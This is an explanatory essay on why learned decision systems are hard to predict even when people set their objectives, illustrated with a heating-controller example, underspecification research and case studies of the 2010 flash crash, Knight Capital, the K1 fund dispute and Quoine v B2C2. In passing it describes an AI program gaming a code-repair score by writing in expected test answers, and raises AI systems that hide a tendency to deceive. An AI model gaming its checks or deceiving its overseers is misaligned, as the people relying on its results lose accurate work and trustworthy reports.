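# Why automated decision systems are hard to predict when their internals are not understood, even though humans chose the objective

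## How a chosen objective becomes a learned decision system

An automated decision system is a computer program that picks actions or sorts cases without a person deciding each one. Banks use such systems to assess loans, investment firms to place trades, hospitals to flag suspicious scans and transport companies to drive cars. A person always chooses the system's objective, which is what it is meant to achieve, such as making a profit, winning a game or arriving safely. The system's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation.

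In a learned system, a training algorithm produces the policy from data or experience, instead of programmers writing it by hand. The people who run the system know its objective, because people set it, but they often cannot tell how it gets from an input to an action. Dario Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* repeats a description of such systems by Chris Olah, his co-founder at the AI company Anthropic, as "grown more than they are built".

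### From an objective to a policy

A hypothetical heating controller for a house reads two thermometers, one in the living room and one in the hall, and decides every minute whether the boiler should be on or off. The objective is to keep the living room at 19 degrees. An engineer writing the policy by hand might need only one line: if the living-room thermometer reads below 19, switch the boiler on; otherwise, leave it off. Anyone who reads that line knows what the controller will do at 18 degrees and at 20, and that the hall thermometer has no effect.

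To train the controller instead, the engineer collects recorded situations, each with its two readings and the right decision, and picks a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A simple formula multiplies each reading by its own parameter, adds the results and switches the boiler on if the sum is below 19. The parameters start at random values. The training algorithm runs the formula on the records, measures how far its decisions are from the right ones, works out whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the error, makes those changes and repeats the process. After enough rounds, the decisions match the records. The engineer chose the objective, the records and the formula, but nobody chose the final parameter values.

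A neural network is the same kind of system but much larger, with many layers of multiplying and adding between the input and the decision. Its internals are its parameters and the intermediate results they produce. Interpretability is the degree to which people can work out from those internals why the system acts as it does. People can do this at a glance when there are only two parameters. Amodei writes that people who look inside a modern language model find matrices of billions of numbers, and that it is not obvious how these produce the model's output.

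Often nobody can supply the right decision for each situation. In reinforcement learning, the system learns by trial and error instead. It acts, receives a reward or doesn't, and the algorithm makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Q-learning, one version of this, keeps an estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. The reward is the objective in numerical form, and here too the policy is learned from the trials.

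In *Position*, a paper on the scientific study of training, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe a trained model as a snapshot of a process shaped by data, objective, architecture and optimisation. On that account, the objective is only one of four factors, so someone who knows it exactly may still know little about the policy.

Before using the system, engineers normally test it on situations that they kept out of training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes what such a test establishes. Training searches for a policy f with a low expected error, E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where X is a situation, Y is the right answer, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong one, and E is the average over the situations from which the training data came. A good test result is evidence that the average error will also be low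 on future cases from the same source. It doesn't guarantee the right answer in any single case, or a low average error on cases from elsewhere. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" when the situations in use differ from the training situations.

### Where the outcome can leave the objective behind

An objective can omit something that people wanted. In *Position*, a paper on how to test AI agents, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) imagine a program that is asked to repair faulty code and is scored on whether the repaired code passes a set of tests. The program can earn full marks by writing in the expected answers for the failing cases, without fixing the fault. They also describe robot-control experiments in which a controller that could only output full power in one direction or the other matched the scores of conventional controllers on standard benchmarks. Such switching can damage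 a physical machine, but the score did not account for damage.

People can find many omissions in an objective by rereading it or by looking at what the system did, without examining the internals. But sometimes nobody has thought of what is missing. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink predicted the diagnosis in the training photographs, so using it improved the network's score. Someone who could read the network's internals and saw that it relied on the ink would have discovered a gap in the objective that was not visible from the score.

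An objective can also leave the means open. Cherep and colleagues give the example of two negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one by persuasion and the other by threats. A record of the messages usually shows which means each negotiator used. Examining a system's internals helps when its behavior does not reveal the means, for instance when the method it states differs from the one it uses.

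When several systems interact, the outcome may be one that no single objective describes. Cherep and colleagues note that an agent which is cautious alone may take risks under competition, and that an analyst then has to model each agent's behaviour given the behaviour of all the others. An analyst who understands one system perfectly knows how it responds to every situation, but not which situations the other systems will create. The analyst would need to understand the internals of all the systems, and then work out or simulate how they interact. Hand-written programs have this problem as much as learned ones do.

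Several policies can score equally in training and behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification: the training data and objective together do not single out one policy, so which one people get depends on accidents of the training run. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when the resulting policy competently pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training. Examining the internals is most useful here, because the policies are by assumption alike in everything the test measured.

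### Several policies, one score

Suppose the two thermometers of the invented heating controller showed the same reading in all the engineer's records. Then the formula gives the right decision whenever its two parameters add up to 1, and training fixes only their sum. The controller follows the living room thermometer if the parameters are 1 and 0, and the hall thermometer if they are 0 and 1. Both policies score 100% on these records, as does every mixture of the two, and the random starting values determine which policy training produces.

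D'Amour and colleagues show the same ambiguity in a standard epidemic model that is simple enough to understand from its equations. It has two parameters: β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the average time they stay infectious. Early in an outbreak nearly everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and the case counts determine only that difference. A β of 0.5 per day with a D of 5 days gives 0.3, and so does a β of 0.4 with a D of 10. In their simulations, parameter pairs that fitted the early data equally well predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart. A forecaster cannot tell from the equations which pair is right, but can see from them that the early data are not enough to settle it, which a good fit alone would not reveal.

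In neural networks the ambiguity is harder to see in advance, and researchers find it by training the same network many times. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting values and other chance elements of training. On the ordinary test of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the classifiers averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated copies of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose roughly twentyfold, to 2.4 points. A classifier's rank on the ordinary test did not reliably predict its rank on the pixelated one. Even on the ordinary photographs, two classifiers with nearly identical scores gave different answers about 16% of the time.

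Better networks reduce the problem but don't remove it. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 networks for each of 20 combinations of medical image type and architecture, varying only the random starting values of the last layer. Statistical tests distinguished only two of the 1,000 networks from the best in their group. Yet the 50 networks in one combination failed to agree unanimously on 1.2% of blood-cell images, and those in another on 50% of breast ultrasounds. These figures include images on which only one of the 50 networks differed from the rest, so two networks drawn at random would disagree less often. Disagreement shrank when a larger architecture was also more accurate, but otherwise changed little.

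Even a seemingly technical choice, such as the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters), can change the predictions a network learns to make. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained networks to forecast how much the prices of S&P 500 shares would swing the next day. In one set of runs, they changed only the optimiser, keeping the starting values and the order of the data the same. The networks' typical errors differed by less than 0.7%, but their predictions differed from each other by 5 to 17% of a typical error. When the researchers used the networks' forecasts to rank shares and build portfolios, the amount of trading varied by up to 58% at similar risk-adjusted returns before costs, so an investor who pays for each trade would face different costs. The model with the lowest average error in their comparison was a short linear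 formula with hand-picked inputs, which anyone can read.

In all these experiments, the divergence arose because the data and the score allowed more than one policy. Opacity then keeps people from seeing which of those policies the system learned.

### What a thousand clean tests can miss

Suppose training has produced the controller that follows the hall thermometer. In later use, sunlight sometimes falls on that thermometer, and in 1 of every 1,000 cases the two readings differ enough to change the decision. The engineer, unaware of this, runs 1,000 independent tests on cases from later use. The probability that no test shows a difference is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, and in that case even a careful engineer would approve the wrong controller. The controller makes 1,440 decisions a day, so it will get one or two wrong on an average day. Errors at that rate hardly matter for a boiler, but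 they would for a system that moves money or steers a car.

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A system that fails at rate p passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, p is about 3/n. Medicine uses the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has suffered. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives it for samples larger than 30, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the engineer can claim only that the controller fails in fewer than about 3 cases per 1,000. Lowering that bound to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such tests.

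The rule holds only if the tests are independent, and 1,000 consecutive minutes of one cloudy day are closer to a single test than to a thousand. The tester must also be able to recognise a failure, which is why *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for harm before they draw conclusions from a report of none. Most importantly, the tests must come from the same distribution as the cases in use, because p is the failure rate among situations like those tested. If the engineer tests only in winter, when no sun reaches the hall, the thermometers' readings never conflict, and a million tests without a failure put a tight bound on the winter failure rate but no bound on the summer rate. D'Amour and colleagues found this problem in networks that detect eye disease from photographs of the retina. Two networks that differed only in their random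 seed gave probabilities that were nearly equally trustworthy for four types of camera that had supplied training images, but clearly differed in trustworthiness for a fifth type that had not.

The engineer could have found out which thermometer the heating controller follows by reading its parameters, without running any tests. The parameters are 0 for the living room and 1 for the hall, so the controller follows the hall thermometer. They don't show how often the sun shines into the hall, because that is a fact about the house.

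If the engineer already suspects the hall thermometer, they can hold a hairdryer to it and see whether the boiler goes off. That one trial is enough, and it is a much better test than a thousand random ones. With two inputs it is easy to try both, but an image classifier takes in many thousands of pixel values, and there are far too many combinations that might matter to try one by one.

### Predicting, explaining and answering for a decision

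Predicting a decision means saying beforehand what the system will do in a given situation. Explaining it means giving its cause afterwards. Being accountable for it means having to answer to other people for what happened, and perhaps compensate them. A tenant who has lived with the sealed controller for ten winters may predict its decisions well without being able to explain them. An engineer who opens the log after a cold afternoon, and finds 24 degrees in the hall and 15 in the living room, can explain a decision that nobody predicted. In both cases, the landlord may be obliged under the lease to provide a warm room.

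An explanation given after the fact can also fit every record and be false. If a controller follows the hall thermometer, "the boiler stayed off because the living room was warm" gives the wrong cause, but it still matches the log on any day when the hall and living room thermometers agreed. The mistake does no harm until someone uses the explanation to predict the next decision.

Biderman and colleagues grant that explaining why a model gave a particular output can be useful, for example to firms concerned with compliance, but consider it of limited scientific value. They would rather know why training produced the behaviour, because that knowledge would carry over to other models. Even without much explanation, developers can forecast a language model's average training error from its size and computing budget with reasonable accuracy, but these forecasts are little help in predicting what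 the model will do for a given user. Where the law requires reasons for a decision, accurate prediction is not enough. Mortgage lenders, for example, must be able to explain their decisions, and Amodei writes that the opacity of these models is a legal bar to using them.

### The thesis and its rival

The thesis to be tested is that people fail to predict learned systems, explain them and settle who answers for them largely because they cannot read the internals. Amodei makes a strong version of the claim about prediction. He argues that because developers do not understand the mechanisms inside their models, they "cannot meaningfully predict" unintended harmful behaviour, and so they struggle to rule it out. Many researchers agree that prediction is hard. In a passage of *International AI Safety Report 2026* quoted by Computer Weekly, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that the behaviour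 of general-purpose models is often difficult to predict "even for developers", and that benchmark results alone are not a reliable guide to real-world risk. They do not say in that passage whether the unreadable internals are the reason.

The rival view is that testing behaviour is enough. In its blunter version, which Biderman and colleagues describe and reject, large-scale experiments, benchmarks and repairs after the fact are sufficient as long as systems keep improving. A more careful version can draw on Cherep and colleagues, although they regard tests and interpretability as complementary. They write M for the score, φ for a property people care about, such as robustness, and π for a policy. If two policies have the same score but differ in that property, so that M(π_A) = M(π_B) while φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B), the score does not identify the property. The tester then needs another measurement,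 B, that differs whenever φ differs. B is taken from the system's actions, often after deliberately changing its surroundings. The hairdryer is such a measurement. If people can always devise a B for the properties they care about, they do not need to understand the internals.

Amodei objects that behaviour is poor evidence of whether a system tends to deceive, and he compares such testing to asking people whether they are terrorists. Thinking of the right B is also harder than the heating controller example suggests.

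Cherep and colleagues point out that interpretability findings about internal mechanisms are hard to turn into descriptions of behaviour that hold across different environments. Biderman and colleagues report that some well-known methods yield plausible interpretations even of untrained networks with random weights, so plausibility is weak evidence that an interpretation is correct. They ask that an interpretation also predict where a model will fail under a controlled distribution shift. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of small language models, adds that models with the same architecture, training text and settings may reach the same ability through different mechanisms, so findings about one model may not apply to another trained the same way.

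If unreadable internals are the main reason automated decision systems are hard to predict, then programs that people can read line by line should surprise their operators much less. Someone who has examined a network's internals should also predict its behavior in unfamiliar situations better than someone who has only tested it. If testing is enough to predict a system's behavior, the surprises should come from cases that someone could have tested but didn't.

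## The 2010 flash crash and Knight Capital: readable programs with unexpected results

Two accidents on US financial markets involved programs that people could read. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about twenty minutes, after a mutual fund company began selling with a program whose rule can be stated in one sentence. On 1 August 2012, the brokerage firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes through software that its own staff maintained. Neither program had learned its rules from data, so the opacity of a trained network cannot explain why the results surprised the people who ran them.

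### A selling rule and the programs around it

The E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares. It trades on an electronic exchange run by CME Group in Chicago. Buyers and sellers post orders in a public list called the order book, and the exchange's computer matches them. A large seller uses up the best-priced offers to buy and then has to accept lower ones unless new buyers arrive, so firms often use a program to split a large order into small pieces.

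The standard account of the crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares. Traders were already nervous that day about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk to $2.65 billion, from nearly $6 billion early in the morning. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a further fall. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) identifies the company as Waddell & Reed.

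The company's program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or how long the sale would take. The last time the company had sold on this scale, its traders entered some orders by hand and used several programs that factored in price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May the same number took twenty minutes. *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a post on the blog Can Turtles Fly, quotes at length a New York Times article which says that Barclays Capital supplied the program and the fund company chose its settings, so people had picked both the objective and the rule.

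The first buyers were probably high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very fast and try to hold little at any moment. By the staffs' count, they accumulated about 3,300 contracts, and they rarely hold more than three or four thousand. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these while trading nearly 140,000 contracts in all. The fund company's program counted all this trading as volume and sold faster, although the market had arguably not yet absorbed the program's earlier sales.

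A simple model shows how such a rule can make a program's own sales trigger more sales. Suppose the program sells s contracts in one minute, and each changes hands k times in that minute as fast traders pass it along. If other trading comes to B contracts a minute, total volume is B + ks, and the program sells 0.09 × (B + ks) in the next minute. With B at 10,000, its sales settle at about 990 a minute if k is 1 and at 9,000 if k is 10. Once k exceeds 1/0.09, or about 11, the program sells more each minute until the order runs out. In the real market, k would have changed from moment to moment. The fund company could read the 0.09 in its own program, but k depended on other firms' programs.

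The E-Mini fell by about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Over roughly the same period, the price dropped another 1.7% and offers to buy fell to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover, while the fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51.

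By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had set their systems to pause when prices moved beyond a threshold, so that staff could check why. The systems paused as intended. Some staff suspected faulty data, others feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about, and a significant number of firms withdrew from the market. Pausing was a sensible precaution for any one firm, but so many paused together that hardly anyone was left to buy. Anyone selling at whatever price was available might find only token offers, which firms post at absurd prices to satisfy a duty to quote. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

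### Five months to an explanation, and a longer dispute

Regulators took nearly five months to explain a fall that lasted less than five minutes. *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010) dates the preliminary report to twelve days after the crash and the full findings to 1 October. The number of parties alone made the work slow. CME Group counted more than 250 firms and 8,300 accounts active in the E-Mini in the hour from 2 p.m. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) concluded that "there was no one culprit" and described how the disruption moved from one market to the next.

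The exchange objected to the role the staffs gave the fund company. CME Group (2010) pointed out that the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's volume, that the company accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline, and that more than half of its selling took place while the market was rising. The staffs' own figures agree with the last point, since they show that the program had sold about 35,000 of the 75,000 contracts by 2:45. The rule would also produce roughly the low share seen in the steepest minutes. A program that sells 9% of the previous minute's volume makes up only 4.5% of the current minute's if volume has doubled.

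But a share of volume is a poor measure of selling pressure when fast traders are passing the same contracts back and forth. By the staffs' count, between 2:32 and 2:45, investors selling to change their long-term holdings sold more than 80,000 contracts net, and investors buying for that purpose bought about 50,000. The gap of about 30,000 contracts was smaller than the number the fund company's program sold in the same period. CME Group, which ran the market, also had an interest in the answer. Its figures show that the order was not overwhelming in ordinary conditions, which is compatible with the staffs' view that it did damage because offers to buy were already scarce.

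*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examines what the other programs did, using records of every E-Mini trade on 6 May and the three days before it, including the accounts on both sides. The researchers grouped the accounts by their behaviour on the three earlier days and measured, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price. For high-frequency traders, this relationship was the same during the crash as before it, but a slower group of intermediaries changed its behaviour. The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a 75,000-contract order for long. An engineer who had watched the high-frequency programs from Monday to Wednesday would have correctly described their behaviour on Thursday, but would have had no reason to expect a crash.

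Even some basic facts about the selling program remained in dispute. Kirilenko and colleagues mention that Nanex, a market data firm, argued that the seller never sent orders priced to trade immediately, while Menkveld and Yueshen, two academics with access to the seller's trading data, found that half its orders were instructions to sell at the market price.

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, the CFTC announced spoofing charges against Navinder Singh Sarao, a futures trader in London (CFTC, 2015). Spoofing means posting orders one intends to cancel so that other traders get a false idea of supply or demand. Sarao's program was adapted from ordinary trading software, and its rule is as easy to state as the fund company's. It posted four to six very large sell orders, kept each at least three or four price steps from the best price on offer, and moved them whenever the market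 moved. Other traders could see the orders but would rarely buy from them.

The details for 6 May come from the settlement described in the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). Sarao's program changed its orders over 81,000 times that day and sold 81 contracts. The orders made up 20 to 29% of the sell side of the book until they disappeared at 2:40 p.m. New York time, a minute before the steep fall began. Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance in the order book, and the court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. He also pleaded guilty in a criminal case, and in January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) says only that his trades "may have contributed" to the sell-off.

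Aldrich and colleagues had already argued, in a draft from January 2016, that Sarao was "highly unlikely" to have caused the crash. They reconstructed the E-Mini order book to the millisecond and tested whether an imbalance far from the current price, like the one his orders created, was followed by price changes. They found little or no relationship. The fund company's order, in that afternoon's nervous market, was enough to explain the data. This is better evidence about the cause than Sarao's admission, because a defendant who settles a case has no special knowledge of how thousands of other accounts reacted to his orders.

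However, some firms' programs may have been searching for imbalances deep in the order book, which could have helped drive slower traders out of the market. Aldrich and colleagues grant that nobody can disprove this after the event. They also noticed that public reports of trades in a large fund tracking the S&P 500 arrived later and later during the fall. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the late reports were labelled as delayed, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. The delay may have been a symptom of heavy trading, or it may have frightened traders into withdrawing. To find out, analysts would have needed to know which data feeds the trading programs used and under what conditions the programs stopped trading, but they did not have the programs' specifications. Each firm may have been able to read its own program perfectly well, but that was little help to anyone trying to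 explain the market.

### An update that missed one server

Knight Capital owned all the relevant code. The main source is the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which the firm settled without admitting or denying the findings. Knight handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. One of its programs, SMARS, received customers' orders ("parent" orders) and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had filled each parent.

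SMARS still contained old code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter that added up the shares already traded and stopped it when the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight's programmers moved that counter to an earlier point in the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. The move had broken it, but the fault had no consequences for seven years because nobody used that code.

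In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading program for small investors at the New York Stock Exchange. Its programmers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July the firm installed the new code in stages on the eight servers that ran SMARS, but a technician missed one of them. Knight did not require a second technician to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

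When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it did not track whether the parent order had been filled. In 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades, an average of almost 19,000 per order. Knight unintentionally ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and having sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume.

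From about 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that mentioned SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Power Peg was the code at fault. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody used them to find the fault after the market opened.

At the opening, senior staff saw a large number of shares piling up in an account that collected trades the firm's systems could not match to an order. Several sources fed that account, so staff could not quickly tell where the shares came from. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that would stop the trading. The monitoring screen did not display limits, and under heavy trading it lagged and showed wrong figures.

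Knight's technicians then looked for the fault while SMARS went on trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. That code was the only thing keeping Power Peg from running there, so incoming orders now activated Power Peg on those servers as well, and the losses grew faster. The attempt was reasonable, because the new code was the most obvious recent change and undoing the latest change is often the quickest way to get a broken system working again.

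Knight estimated its loss at $440 million the day after the accident, but the SEC's figure of more than $460 million is the better one to use because it is what the firm finally lost on the unwanted positions. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that the losses brought the firm close to bankruptcy. The $12 million fine came from the SEC's first action under a rule, adopted six months after the flash crash, that requires brokers to have controls on the orders they send to the market (SEC 2013).

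### Reading the code and foreseeing the behaviour

A program's code, like the heating controller's parameters, doesn't show which situations the program will run in. Someone who read the fund company's rule could have predicted that it would keep selling in a collapsing market, because the rule didn't depend on price. But they couldn't have told from the rule whether the market would collapse. That depended on how scarce buyers were and on what hundreds of other firms' programs did when volume rose, including programs that were reacting to the fund company's sales.

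Knight's problem was different. Its programmers could have read the Power Peg code and seen that nothing would make it stop, but they had no reason to look because they believed it would never run again. An interpretability gap is the difference between what people know about a system's internals and what they would need to know to predict or explain a decision. This gap was wide at Knight on the morning of 1 August, even though every line of the software was readable. The technicians had minutes to find out which part of the program was sending the orders, so code that would take a calm programmer an afternoon to understand was not much more useful to them than code nobody could understand.

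Testing could have caught the fault at Knight. The SEC found that a retest in 2005 could have shown that the counter no longer worked, and that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the whole event. Knight could also have sent each server a trial order with the flag set, away from the live market. The fund company had no comparable test. It could have run its program against recorded prices, but recorded prices don't react to new sales, and a realistic test would have needed the other firms' programs under the conditions of that afternoon. Aldrich and colleagues instead built a simulated market, in which the risk of a crash depended on the ratio of fast traders who take up existing offers to slower investors. Such a simulation can show that a market is fragile without predicting the day it will crash.

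These two accidents show that being able to read a program's code isn't enough to predict what it will do when it runs. They can't establish more than that, because investigators write about the days when trading software fails, not the far larger number of days when readable programs do what their operators expect. Unreadable programs may well surprise people more often, but to find out, we would need to compare the two kinds over many ordinary days.

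Readable code clearly helped after the failure. The SEC could trace Knight's loss through the reused flag and the missed server to a counter moved in 2005, and could name the precautions that would have prevented the loss. Anyone with the old software can check these claims, for example by putting the counter back and seeing whether the trading stops. Deleting the old code was also certain to work, because deleted code cannot run. A trained network usually has no such line to delete. Readable code mattered less for assigning responsibility. The SEC punished Knight for having no check on the orders leaving SMARS and no automatic stop when losses mounted, and it could have found both failings without reading any of Power Peg.

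After the flash crash, investigators learned the fund company's exact rule, and nobody disputes its 9% volume target. For the other programs, outside researchers had only records of orders and trades. Kirilenko and colleagues could use these to establish how the fast traders' holdings had moved with the price. They could not determine what would have made any particular program buy, sell or withdraw if Sarao's orders had not been in the order book.

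## The K1 fund dispute: an investor, a manager and trades made on a computer's signals

Knight Capital wrote, installed and ran the software that caused its loss, so the loss was clearly its own. Responsibility is harder to settle when different companies build a system, run it and supply the money. *Tyndaris v VWM*, an English High Court case, concerned an investment account that lost about $22 million in a few months of trading on signals from a computer system called K1.

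### An account without human intervention

The fullest public account of the dispute is a Bloomberg article, based on court filings, that Financial Advisor magazine carried while the case awaited trial. In March 2017 Samathur Li Kin-kan, a wealthy Hong Kong investor, had lunch in Dubai with Raffaele Costa, the head of the investment manager Tyndaris. Costa described a fund that artificial intelligence alone would manage. The Austrian company 42.cx had developed the fund's system, K1, which would comb news and social media for signs of investors' mood and use them to predict the price of US stock futures. K1 would then send orders to a broker and adjust its strategy as it learned.

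Later that year, Tyndaris agreed to manage an account for Li's investment company, VWM, by trading on K1's signals. Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019), by lawyers who had read both sides' written arguments, explains that VWM wanted no human intervention, to keep emotion and bias out of the trading. Costa had shown Li simulations with double-digit returns. Li put in $250 million of his own money, and borrowing from Citigroup brought the total to $2.5 billion.

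Trading began in December 2017. K1 made at most one trade a day, in the morning, and sometimes went days without trading because it found no strong trend. On 14 February 2018 it ordered $1.5 billion of S&P 500 futures because it predicted that the index would rise. New figures then showed US inflation rising faster than expected, and the index fell. The position had a 1.4% stop-loss, meaning that the broker would sell if the position lost that much. The fall triggered the stop-loss, the account lost $20.5 million, and the index recovered within hours. Anyone who knew the position's size and the stop-loss could have calculated the approximate loss, since 1.4% of $1.5 billion is $21 million. The loss was roughly 8% of Li's own $250 million, because most of the money at stake was borrowed.

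### Who set the stop-loss

VWM told Tyndaris to suspend trading. Tyndaris then sued for about $3 million in unpaid fees, and VWM counterclaimed for its losses, alleging that Tyndaris had misrepresented what K1 could do.

According to Financial Advisor, Li claimed Costa had told him that K1 would use its own "deep-learning capability" to choose a stop-loss each day based on market conditions such as volatility. Li's lawyers argued that a system that sophisticated would not have sold on 14 February. Costa denied saying this and claimed he had told Li that people would set the level. Li also said he had expected K1 to trade at the best moments during the day, but Costa's lawyers said Costa had described this as a later ambition. The two men also disagreed about how thoroughly Tyndaris had tested K1 on past data, and Tyndaris said it had never guaranteed a profit.

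Daniel Mattes, the founder of 42.cx, told Bloomberg that his company had not designed K1 to set stop-losses. K1 produced one kind of signal that Tyndaris could use to enter a position and another that it could use to leave or change one. According to Financial Advisor, he added that it was up to Tyndaris to decide whether and how to act on the signals. Mattes had an interest in saying this because it shifted blame away from his company. His statement fits Costa's claim that people were to set the stop-loss, but conflicts with Simmons & Simmons' description, in which K1 would set it by algorithm.

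If Mattes is right, "the AI decided" is true of only half of what happened on 14 February. The account held futures that morning because of K1's signal, but a person chose the level at which the broker would sell, and selling there turned a fall of a few hours into a permanent loss. That level is a single number, as readable as the 9% in the fund company's program in 2010, so nobody needs to look inside a network to explain the choice.

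The parties settled in May 2020, according to the law firm Collyer Bristow, and there appears to be no judgment on the merits. The accounts of what Costa promised, how well Tyndaris tested K1 and who set the stop-loss therefore remain allegations and denials. The wider question of who is liable for harm caused by AI is also still open in England. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, began consulting on it in January 2026, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2026).

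### Ten bitcoins for a coin worth 0.04

The Singapore Court of Appeal considered a similar question in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), though the programs in that case were hand-written. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed nearly all the standing offers to buy and sell on it, using a program that took its prices from other exchanges. B2C2 traded there with software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost alone. The software calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. In case there were too few orders to do this, Boonen set a fallback price of 10 bitcoins for selling one unit of the cryptocurrency ether. The market price at the time of the dispute was about 0.04 bitcoins.

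On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to its own program, which could no longer fetch outside prices and stopped placing new orders. Over the next six days the number of remaining orders fell. Using the few that were left, Quoine's platform calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether no longer had enough collateral. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer, which by then was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades the customers paid about 3,092 bitcoins, more than they had, for ether worth about 12 bitcoins. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

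One of Quoine's defences was mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a term and the other side knew. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side didn't know but should have, and behaved unconscionably. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades while they were happening, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

The majority looked at the programmer's state of mind. They called B2C2's software deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input, and reasoned that such a program does only what its programmer told it to. A court can therefore work backwards from the output to the person who chose it. The majority asked whether Boonen, when he set the fallback price, knew or ought to have known that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and whether he meant to exploit that. They concluded that he did not. He mainly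 wanted to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he could have anticipated these trades only by foreseeing "a perfect storm of events".

The majority also found that the customers had been mistaken about how the platform would work, not about a term of the contract. That finding alone defeated part of the defence, so the outcome did not depend entirely on the reasoning about Boonen's knowledge. Under Quoine's own terms, completed orders were irreversible, and the court held that Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling them.

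Jonathan Mance, who dissented, gave more weight to an e-mail that Boonen sent Quoine the morning after the trades, with a subject line that began "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. In his view, any such trader would have seen a fundamental error, so Quoine was entitled to undo them.

### A price that nobody chose

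Suppose that B2C2's price had come from a trained network. Tracing the 10-bitcoin price back to its source would lead to parameters that nobody picked, and the developers could truthfully say that they had never thought about such a price. A network trained to make a profit might learn to post absurd offers because careless buyers sometimes accept them. Its developers would then have exploited other people's mistakes without knowing it, and they would usually be cleared under the majority's test, which depends on the programmer's state of mind.

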